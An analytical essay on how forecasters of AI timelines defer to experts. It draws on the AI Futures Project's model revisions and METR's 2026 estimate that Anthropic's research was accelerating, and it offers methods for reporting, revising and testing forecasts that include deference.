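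*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) already drew on expert feedback, as well as trend extrapolations and war games. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028.

### Why the group didn't rely on experts

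*AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's December post introducing a new forecasting model, considered trusting the experts but found nothing close to a consensus. Published AI researchers had given 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030, and Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about 2027 and 2028. The authors also doubted that most experts had thought much about forecasting AGI, because the researchers' answers had changed so much with the form of the question. They concluded that they had to make their own forecast.

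The better reason for this is that most of the experts hadn't studied the question. Their disagreement alone wouldn't justify it, since a forecaster can pool conflicting views and accept a wide distribution. But lack of study is a reason to discount survey respondents, and much less a reason to discount the few people who have spent years on timelines. The group used those people's work. Like Cotra's biological anchors report and the later models that built on it, the new model tracks growth in the computing power used for training. Borrowing a method after examining it isn't deference, though, and the group didn't adopt anyone's predicted date.

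The model has three stages. The first extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI reaches the level of an Automated Coder (AC), meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second estimates how long AI would then take to match the best human researchers at *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. An AI with both this skill and an AC's coding ability is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The third estimates how quickly a SAR would improve itself, up to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) and beyond. Some inputs come from data, and each author guesses the rest.

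The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Most of the change came from modeling how AI speeds up AI research differently, and less of it came from new evidence about AI.

### Adjusting the output by judgment

With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for AC was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032 and raised the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for the chance that a shortage of training data would slow progress more than the model assumed. He had made a similar correction to the previous model, moving its median from December 2028 to 2030, and he thought that correction had turned out well. But the milestone hadn't arrived, so he was judging the earlier correction by his newer beliefs, and its apparent success was a weak reason to trust the new one.

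Kokotajlo's intuition was that AC was less than five years away, but the model gave a later date. He mostly went with the model because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. He still gave his intuition some weight because it had served him well in an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote almost entirely from intuition. Relying on the model resembles deferring to an expert, except that he had helped build the model and could inspect how it produced its estimate.

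Both men soon moved back toward earlier dates. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. METR had revised its time-horizon test, and new models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

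Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AC would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady trend with a four-month doubling time, cutting the required horizon to a third saves about 1.6 doublings, or six months. In December he had favored the forecasting model over his intuition, but this time his intuition changed the date by changing one of the model's inputs.

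### The doubling time

In August the AI Futures Project added two more ways to estimate when AC would arrive. The authors' favourite uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so the quantity to follow is uplift minus one. If it doubles every $D$ months, the wait for AC is

$$T = D \log_2 \frac{U_{\text{AC}} - 1}{U_0 - 1},$$

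where $U_0$ is today's uplift and $U_{\text{AC}}$ is the uplift that corresponds to AC. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for today's uplift, 20 for AC and five months for the doubling time.

The estimate of the doubling time started from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another that came seven months later. Uplift minus one had gone from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But the later model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-run trend in capabilities, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo expected staff to overestimate how much AI helps them, but if they always exaggerate the gain in the same proportion, the doubling time doesn't change. The two figures also weren't quite comparable, because the 1.25 was a median among heavy users of Claude Code,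 Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean.

Kokotajlo had an argument for a doubling time of 3.5 months, but he used five months. He was partly deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had a subjective sense that the doubling time was longer.

As uplift rises from 2 to 20, uplift minus one rises from 1 to 19, which takes $\log_2 19$, or 4.25, doublings. At five months per doubling, AC is about 21 months away, in May 2028. At 3.5 months per doubling, it is 15 months away, in November 2027. Deferring on this one input moved the simple model's date by six months.

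Kokotajlo didn't say how much weight he gave his colleagues. The same shift of a month and a half could come from giving half the weight to colleagues who would say 6.5 months, or a quarter of the weight to colleagues who would say 9.5 months.

Greenblatt also affected the starting point, today's uplift, which Kokotajlo estimated from several sources. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported 4. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all the labour in AI research and development, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. The table shows how many months away AC would be for different starting points and doubling times.

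| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 17 | 24 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 |

Without Greenblatt's estimate, Kokotajlo might have put today's uplift at 2.5. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, AC would then have been 13 months away, and deference would have added eight months instead of six. A reader who pools Kokotajlo's forecast with Greenblatt's own would count Greenblatt's opinion yet again.

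### Deferring on an input or on the date

Kokotajlo deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt on the one input where he thought they knew something and kept his own views on everything else, rather than moving his final date toward theirs. This also made the disagreement easier to settle. Starting from 2 in August 2026, uplift would reach about 3.3 by February 2027 with a five-month doubling time, and about 4.3 with a 3.5-month one. Forecasters could see which is closer before AC arrives, although measuring uplift well enough to tell them apart would be hard.

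Deferring on a single input is risky because a person's estimates of different inputs depend on one another. Suppose one researcher thinks uplift is 2 today and that uplift minus one doubles every 4.7 months, while another thinks uplift is already 4 but that uplift minus one doubles only every 7.5 months. Both expect AC in 20 months. If the first researcher, out of respect for the second, averages their doubling times but keeps his own estimate of current uplift, he gets a doubling time of 6.1 months and his forecast becomes 26 months, six months later than either of them originally expected.

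A forecaster who defers to someone on a single input also misses the adjustments that person makes outside the model. Lifland lengthened his timeline to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, and borrowing only his doubling time leaves out both adjustments. It is safer to run the model with each person's complete set of inputs, let each person adjust the result, and pool the dates. Lifland's inputs and adjustments were already available, but Kokotajlo would have had to ask Greenblatt for the rest of his estimates.

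### Three methods with one answer

The August forecast combined the uplift method with the old one based on time horizons and a new one based on the revenue of the leading AI company. Each author chose weights for the three, and uplift got the most weight. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave basically the same date for AC, "independently". He had guessed the inputs before the group calculated the dates, so he hadn't knowingly steered them toward one answer. He took the agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

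The methods were less independent than that suggests. Each sets the level of capability at which AC arrives, and the same model then turns that level into a date. If the model's projected growth in computing power is wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The evidence overlaps too, because a better coding agent has a longer time horizon, helps engineers more and brings in more revenue.

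One person, who had published a median of mid-2028 in April, also guessed the inputs for all three methods. The revenue method left a lot of room for judgment. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold as its median for current growth. A hundredfold rise takes two years at tenfold a year, about 2.4 years at sevenfold and about 2.9 years at fivefold. The authors acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously toward their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his.

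Kokotajlo then added a fourth comparison, with *AI 2027*. In February, he and Lifland had calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August, Kokotajlo thought 75% was closer, which implied AC in mid-2027, while 60% would have implied early 2028. He called this another interesting convergence. But the group had written the scenario, and it tracked progress partly by its own estimate of uplift.

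If the errors of three methods have a correlation of 0.6, the methods provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, so the agreement here was weak evidence. Kokotajlo didn't give it much weight. He made his forecast for AC slightly more confident than the model's, and moved it one month earlier because of the comparison with the scenario. Brendan Halstead, their co-author, made his forecast less confident than the model's. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

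### METR's estimate

The biggest change of the year came from outside the group. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the assessment.

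They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain.

The measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said the gap could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

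Anthropic's own estimate was similar. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. In the private version of the company's report, the central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's figure is weaker confirmation than it looks, because it is based on the company's data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

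Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still disclose its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, much of which it said was open to several plausible interpretations. Readers can examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR on the rest. This is close to the best case for deferring, since METR had information nobody else could get and wasn't selling the product. But METR was still uncertain, and readers who treat "about twice" as exactly twice are more confident than METR was.

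### The November forecasts

Five days later, Lifland and colleagues published their update, in which all six authors expected SAR in 2027. Before that, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the six, with a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. They calculated that AI alone was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the measured gain ($1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$). The same calculation gives only 1.3 with the factor of 1.4 that METR found for all developers.

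A speed-up of 1.7 would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August the group had judged progress to be slower than in the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's own model, which was the most aggressive.

Someone who fully believed the 4% should have needed strong evidence to accept the new figure. If METR's findings were ten times as likely with a speed-up of at least 1.7 as without one, the probability would rise from 4% to only 29%. To reach 70%, the findings would have to be about 56 times as likely. The authors could reasonably move further because they had never fully trusted the model, and a result that is nearly impossible under the model is a reason to think the model is wrong. They looked for the fault but couldn't firmly conclude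 where it was.

They then forecast SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's own reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift gained with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
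| Tom Davidson's toy model, if better software alone keeps speeding up progress | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but most of the methods also use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the small minority of the model's runs that had reached 1.7 by November. When the authors also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. The straight-line method is the most useful check because it assumes only that the recent pace is real and will continue, not that automation will speed up progress any further.

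Other people were updating on the same report and on one another's views. The day after METR published it, Cotra (2026) judged in the post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but hadn't taken part in the project or seen the unredacted report. She thanked Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. She has also written that she defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. A few days later, Häggström (2026) cited Cotra in *Crunch time is now more than ever* as one of the commentators best placed to understand the issue. Someone persuaded by Häggström would be relying on Cotra, who was relying on METR's account of evidence that neither she nor Häggström had seen.

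### Objections

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but by 22 November he thought people were updating too quickly. He doubted that SAR would lead quickly to TED-AI, and he argued that AI deserved less of the credit for Anthropic's acceleration. METR had found that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't a major cause, but it hadn't ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. One of Greenblatt's models implies that doubling the usual growth rate of computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI, leaving a factor of about 1.6 to explain. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic would have bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, so part of this effect is arguably due to AI as well.

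He also distrusts the staff's reports. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's workplace chat, staff estimated their own speed-up at 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and Cotra had both used them to explain the acceleration. Tadepalli later calculated that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would do better to fire 98% of its researchers than to give up frontier AI, and he doubted its researchers would agree to that. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to keep frontier AI, which by his calculation means a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. That figure probably understates the total benefit, because the researchers were comparing frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. Still, 1.3 and 12 are so far apart that at least one way of asking must be badly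 misleading.

His other evidence is that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models had caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks, although the company's own results on research automation looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. Google DeepMind shouldn't have caught up so easily if AI-driven research were already deciding the race. Tadepalli acknowledges that Anthropic and OpenAI may still be ahead with unreleased models.

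These objections are mostly about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. They weaken the filtered model, which depends on the 1.7 figure, more than they weaken the straight-line forecast. That forecast would fail if Anthropic couldn't keep up the recent pace, for instance because it came from a one-time purchase of computing power.

Zvi Mowshowitz's views were closer to the group's. He had covered METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) and noted that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. In his response to the new forecasts, he put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather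 than a serious possibility.

He also thought that many of the updates were months late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace of progress, and he asked what people had expected METR to find when it looked inside the companies. That is a fair criticism of anyone who believed the companies. Forecasters who doubted them had a reason to wait for METR, because the companies have an interest in the answer. Those forecasters would have been right to update partially on the companies' statements and fully once METR confirmed them.

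### Whether deferring helped

It is too early to say whether Kokotajlo should have kept his figure of 3.5 months. Staff's reported uplift rose from 4 to 12 between the April survey and the October polls, which implies a doubling time of about 3.2 months and favours his own reading. But his colleagues may have been discounting this kind of self-report, and Tadepalli's figures from OpenAI suggest they had good reason to. The surveys and the polls also may not have asked about the same work.

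If the shorter doubling time turns out to be right, that won't show deferring was a bad policy. Suppose two colleagues are closer to the truth than Kokotajlo on 60% of the inputs they disagree about. Moving toward their estimates will then usually help, but it will take him further from the truth on the other 40%, and the doubling time may be one of those inputs.

The episode is more informative about errors that colleagues share. Deferring on the doubling time changed Kokotajlo's forecast by six months at most in the simple model, while METR's report moved his median for SAR by about a year or more. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had chosen different inputs and adjusted the results in different directions, but all three were using a model that hardly allowed for what METR reported, so deferring to one another couldn't correct that. If METR's report is right, Redwood Research had missed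 this too. Its *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of powerful AI by then at about 6%, and its author thanked Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion.

In December 2025, the group called Anthropic and OpenAI, which were talking about 2027 and 2028, the most extreme forecasters. If it had decided in advance to give those dates a small weight, its forecasts would have moved in the direction they later went. It would be hindsight to say that the group should have adopted the dates themselves, which came from companies with products to sell and weren't for exactly the same milestone.

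Because the authors had built a model instead of adopting other people's dates, they could see how badly METR's estimate fitted their assumptions and calculate new dates within days. Kokotajlo also published both uplift figures, 3.5 and 5, so later measurements can show which was closer. A few dozen such pairs would begin to show whether his colleagues' opinions improve his inputs.

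## Reporting and revising a forecast that includes deference

Few people who defer on timelines explain their deference as fully as Kokotajlo did in August. Someone who hears only "2028" can't tell whose judgment went into the forecast or correct it when one of those people changes their mind.

### What to publish

Clarke argued in his 2022 post for disclosing how one defers. He worried that people hold their timelines too firmly because they think they have more evidence than they do, and that a community that keeps hearing the same dates will think it has mostly settled the question. He also thought that people who mostly talk to each other may converge on a date without good reason. Someone who never describes how they defer can also avoid checking whether their method makes sense. He allowed that convergence isn't always bad, because different groups should do serious work on different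 assumptions about timing.

His remedy takes a sentence or two, and he offered some sample wordings. In one, the speaker has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into the biological anchors framework, gets a median of 2030, and says they don't know whether they accept its assumptions. In another, the speaker says "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines" because she seems to have thought about it most. In the last, the speaker has no independent view and says "I honestly don't know who to defer to". This last answer is useful because anyone collecting opinions can leave it out, whereas they would have counted "median 2040" from the same person as a vote.

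Clarke also wants people to ask others how they reached their dates. Gaensbauer had tried this for a year and reported that people often didn't answer, or said only that they had heard it from a lot of people.

A forecast that others will build on needs more detail than a conversation does. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, shows how little space the basics take. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, and then gives the argument. A forecaster who defers should also publish the forecast without deference, each expert's weight, and the date of every input. The policy analyst could write:

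> After deferring to two researchers, I put the probability that TED-AI arrives before 2030, whether or not anyone slows development, at 35%. My own estimate is 20%, after a month of reading; I last changed it on 2 November 2026. I give my estimate a weight of 0.5, Researcher A's 0.3 and Researcher B's 0.2. I guess that A's estimate is 60%, from an essay she published in September, and that B's is 35%, from a podcast he recorded in July. The two researchers share much of their evidence. None of these figures takes METR's November report into account.

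A reader who already consults researcher A can take the 20% and ignore the rest, and a reader who thinks the analyst has misread B can replace the number for B with a better one.

The dates of the forecasts being deferred to are easy to leave out, but they matter a lot. In an earlier comment, Greenblatt said his view was pretty similar to a common one that had a median around 2035–2050 and perhaps a 25% chance in the next six years. In 2026 he gave full automation of AI research and development a 50% chance within five years. The milestones aren't quite the same, but someone who read the older comment without checking its date could easily put his median a decade too late.

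Most audiences won't read a statement like the analyst's. A reader of *Broad Timelines* asked Ord what to tell friends who don't think in distributions. He suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. That sentence makes the deference explicit and gives a range.

### What deference does to a research community

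Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks deference is necessary but often done badly. He distinguishes deferring to someone because they probably know better from deferring to authority, as when an employee follows a plan they doubt. The first kind lets people use knowledge they could never gather themselves, and deferring to authority lets large groups work together. Problems start when people confuse the two. If a director tells a team to plan for TED-AI in 2030 only so that everyone prepares for the same date, the team may come to believe that TED-AI will arrive in 2030.

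Some of the drawbacks he lists affect the person who defers. They get less practice at forming views, and they may not notice when they have learned enough to stop deferring. They may also know too little about what the expert thinks. His extreme case is Sarah, who defers to what she imagines Aditi would say, based on an article she read. An expert-deference model does the same whenever it uses a guess about an expert's view. He adds that poor communication does more damage to questions about what to do than to questions of fact, so it is less of a problem for forecasters than for someone who also copies an expert's career plan.

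Deference also causes problems for the group. New evidence is slow to reach people at the end of a long chain of deference, and nobody can tell how many people arrived at a view independently. Cotton-Barratt is therefore less worried about a whole community deferring to one expert report or prediction market, because everyone can see that this is happening.

Emrik replied to him that effective altruism was in surprisingly good shape. If people mostly defer to those of higher status, and those at the top avoid conforming, opinions rarely get passed back to the people they came from. On AI timelines, though, the people at the top defer to each other. For example, Kokotajlo and Cotra both defer to Greenblatt.

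Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in a short LessWrong post that people should defer less. When everyone updates on everyone else, he wrote, the group has fewer new ideas, information cascades form, and people hold vaguer versions of beliefs that their originators could have defended. He thinks people should generally state their own view, even if that makes their statements less accurate on average, because listeners learn more from it.

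A simple model shows how his counterintuitive claim could be right. In it, ten forecasters each have private evidence about a date. The errors in that evidence are independent and typically 10 years. All ten have also read the same public forecast, whose typical error is 6 years. A forecaster who combines the two sensibly gives the public forecast about 74% of the weight.

| What each forecaster reports | Typical error of one report | Typical error of the average of ten |
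|---|---|---|
| Private evidence only | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| Private evidence and the public forecast | 5.1 years | 4.5 years |

Deferring to the public forecast halves each person's error but makes the group's average less accurate, because all ten reports now contain that forecast's error. Someone who had the ten private views and the public forecast separately could combine them to reduce the error to 2.8 years.

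The model assumes that the private errors are independent, and one of Larsen's critics challenged this. People who reason for themselves inside the same community still hear the same counterarguments and start from similar assumptions, so their own views may also share a good deal of error. The critic wanted people to be clearer about which parts of their reasoning are their own.

Greenblatt, who works at Redwood Research, wrote in a comment on *Broad Timelines* that he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to his view without deference, to avoid cascades. Deferring would widen his distribution and move his median later, but it would also raise his probability of very short timelines. He can't fully separate his views with and without deference, because he formed his opinions by talking to many people.

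Greenblatt's compromise gives listeners more independent evidence, but they can't work out either of his views from the number he states. The probabilities in his comment appear to be the ones in *Timelines to what?*, the career-planning post that mostly defers to him. Its writer had decisions to make, for which Greenblatt's all-things-considered view would have been more useful. Greenblatt thinks the difference is small, so using the compromise probably did little harm.

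Publishing both numbers avoids most of this. It doesn't address Larsen's worry that people who are allowed to defer will stop thinking, and nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. A researcher whose two numbers are always identical should probably suspect that they no longer have an independent forecast.

### When there is no time to investigate

Larsen's argument is about what people should say, and it is much weaker as advice on what to do. Suppose the director of a charity has until Friday to choose between a one-year fellowship programme and a four-year one. She would choose the one-year programme if she thought TED-AI had at least a 25% chance of arriving before 2030. After a weekend's reading, she puts the chance at 5%, while the researchers she trusts average 45%. If she gives her own estimate a fifth of the weight and theirs the rest, she gets 37% and chooses the one-year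 programme.

Acting on the 5% wouldn't protect anyone from a cascade. Her weekend's reading contains almost no evidence that the researchers lack, so the community loses almost nothing when she defers, provided she tells people she did. Cotton-Barratt's conditions fit her well, because a good answer matters a lot compared with the effort of finding out whom to trust, and she doesn't hope to master the subject.

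Even the director can defer better with little effort. Larsen suggests that people who defer to superforecasters on AI arrange to talk to one and see whether the arguments hold up. The director could also spend half an hour asking one of her researchers about something she would otherwise have to guess.

### A routine for revising

A forecast that includes deference goes out of date in more ways than an ordinary one, because the experts can change their minds without the forecaster hearing about it. Checking every day would waste time, but a few kinds of event justify revisiting the model.

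| Event | What to change |
|---|---|
| An expert publishes a new forecast | Replace the guess with it, and record how far off the guess was |
| A result falls outside the range the forecaster expected | The forecaster's own view first, then the guess for each expert |
| One expert says she defers to another, or they start sharing evidence | The groups and weights |
| A government or company deliberately slows development | Every forecast that assumed no slowdown |
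| Three months pass without any of these | Inputs that have gone stale, and probabilities for dates that are now closer |

News is most easily counted twice in the second row. Suppose the analyst is at 35% when METR's report appears. She thinks it should raise everybody's probability by 10 points, so she moves her combined forecast to 45%. Over the next two weeks, her two researchers publish updates, each 10 points higher because of the same report. Together they hold half the weight in her forecast, so putting in their new figures counts the report again and raises her forecast by another 5 points, to 50%.

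She can prevent this by never adjusting the combined number directly. On the day of the report she raises her own view from 20% to 30% and her guesses for the researchers from 60% to 70% and from 35% to 45%:

$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.45.$$

If the first researcher then publishes 72%, the analyst replaces the 70% with it, and her forecast rises by only 0.6 points because she had already predicted most of the researcher's update. To keep track, she only needs to note beside each input whether it allows for the report. Leaving the researchers at their old figures would have been the opposite mistake and would have given a forecast of 40%.

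She also needs to keep deference out of her own view. If she reads the first researcher's reaction and raises her 30% to 35% because the researcher sounded alarmed, she has counted the researcher's report yet again. Emrik warned that the two kinds of view mix over time, and she can use her written record of her independent impression to check whether this is happening.

Forecasters should drop an expert less often than they change a guess. The clearest reason to drop one is that the expert now mostly defers to somebody already in the model. Cotra explained her deference by saying that Greenblatt and engineers at METR and Redwood understood the conceptual arguments about as well as she did and had far more hands-on experience with frontier AI. A forecaster who accepted that explanation would have moved most of Cotra's weight on timelines to them, at least until Cotra's work changed.

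Another reason to reconsider deferring to an expert is that the forecaster can no longer predict what she will say. If the forecaster's 80% ranges for her answers are well calibrated and the questions are unrelated, three answers in a row will fall outside those ranges less than 1% of the time. Three such misses usually mean that the forecaster has misunderstood the expert, so asking her about them is a better first response than dropping her. If she won't answer and hasn't published anything for a year, the forecaster has little left to defer to.

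A single bad forecast is a poor reason to stop deferring to an expert, and disagreeing with her is a worse one. The temptation to drop experts is strongest right after surprising news, when the ones who look foolish are often those who disagreed with the forecaster. It helps to write down in advance what would justify dropping each expert, and then to ask whether the forecaster would have kept someone with the same record whose timelines were closer to the forecaster's own.

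### Testing whether deference helps

A forecaster can check all this by keeping two logs. For each question that will resolve within a year or so, she writes down her independent impression, then looks at what the experts think and writes down her all-things-considered view. Once the answers are in, she compares the Brier scores of the two logs. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities,

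$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Here are five invented questions, on which the analyst gave the experts half the weight.

| Event | Own view | With deference | Happened? | Squared error, own | Squared error, with deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A time horizon passes a set length | 0.30 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.490 | 0.250 |
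| A benchmark score passes a set level | 0.60 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| A company's revenue passes a set figure | 0.40 | 0.60 | No | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| A new rule on chip exports takes effect | 0.20 | 0.35 | No | 0.040 | 0.123 |
| A company releases a model by a set date | 0.50 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.220 | 0.183 |

Deferring improved her score by 17%. But if the time horizon had fallen just short, her own view would have scored 0.140 and the forecast that included deference 0.183, so deference would have looked harmful.

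The logs can also suggest a weight. If $e_i$ is the experts' average on question $i$ and $p_i$ is now the forecaster's own view, the total weight on the experts that would have given the best Brier score is

$$d = \frac{\sum_i (e_i - p_i)(y_i - p_i)}{\sum_i (e_i - p_i)^2}.$$

For these five questions, $d$ is 0.56, close to the half she used. Changing the one outcome makes $d$ −0.10, which would mean moving away from the experts, so five questions are too few to set weights from.

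The number needed depends on how far deference moves the forecast. Suppose it moves her by $\delta$ on each question and takes her to the correct probability, which is near 50%. The expected improvement in her Brier score is then $\delta^2$, and luck gives each question's improvement a standard deviation of about $\delta$. For the expected improvement to be twice its standard error she needs

$$N \approx \frac{4}{\delta^2}$$

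independent questions. That is about 180 if deference moves her by 15 percentage points and about 45 if it moves her by 30. Even then the result has only about an even chance of clearing that bar, and for an 80% chance she needs roughly twice as many.

A 15-point move in this example improves the score by 8%, which is realistic to hope for. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a similar figure from the research project that identified the superforecasters, where teams of ordinary forecasters beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%.

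Questions about AI are also far from independent, as the 2022 tournament showed. With a correlation of only 0.05 between results, 200 questions provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and no number of questions can provide more than 20 independent ones would. So the log should cover several years and include subjects that don't all depend on the pace of progress, such as regulation and chip supply. It can skip questions on which the two views are nearly the same, since those provide almost no evidence about deference.

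The test will probably understate how much other people's views have helped her. She formed her independent impression after years of reading the same researchers, so the logs measure only the value of the final adjustment toward their views. Several forecasters could pool their logs to get an answer sooner, as long as they choose different questions. This would test how well deference works for people like them, but a member who chose experts badly could still be making her own forecasts worse by deferring.
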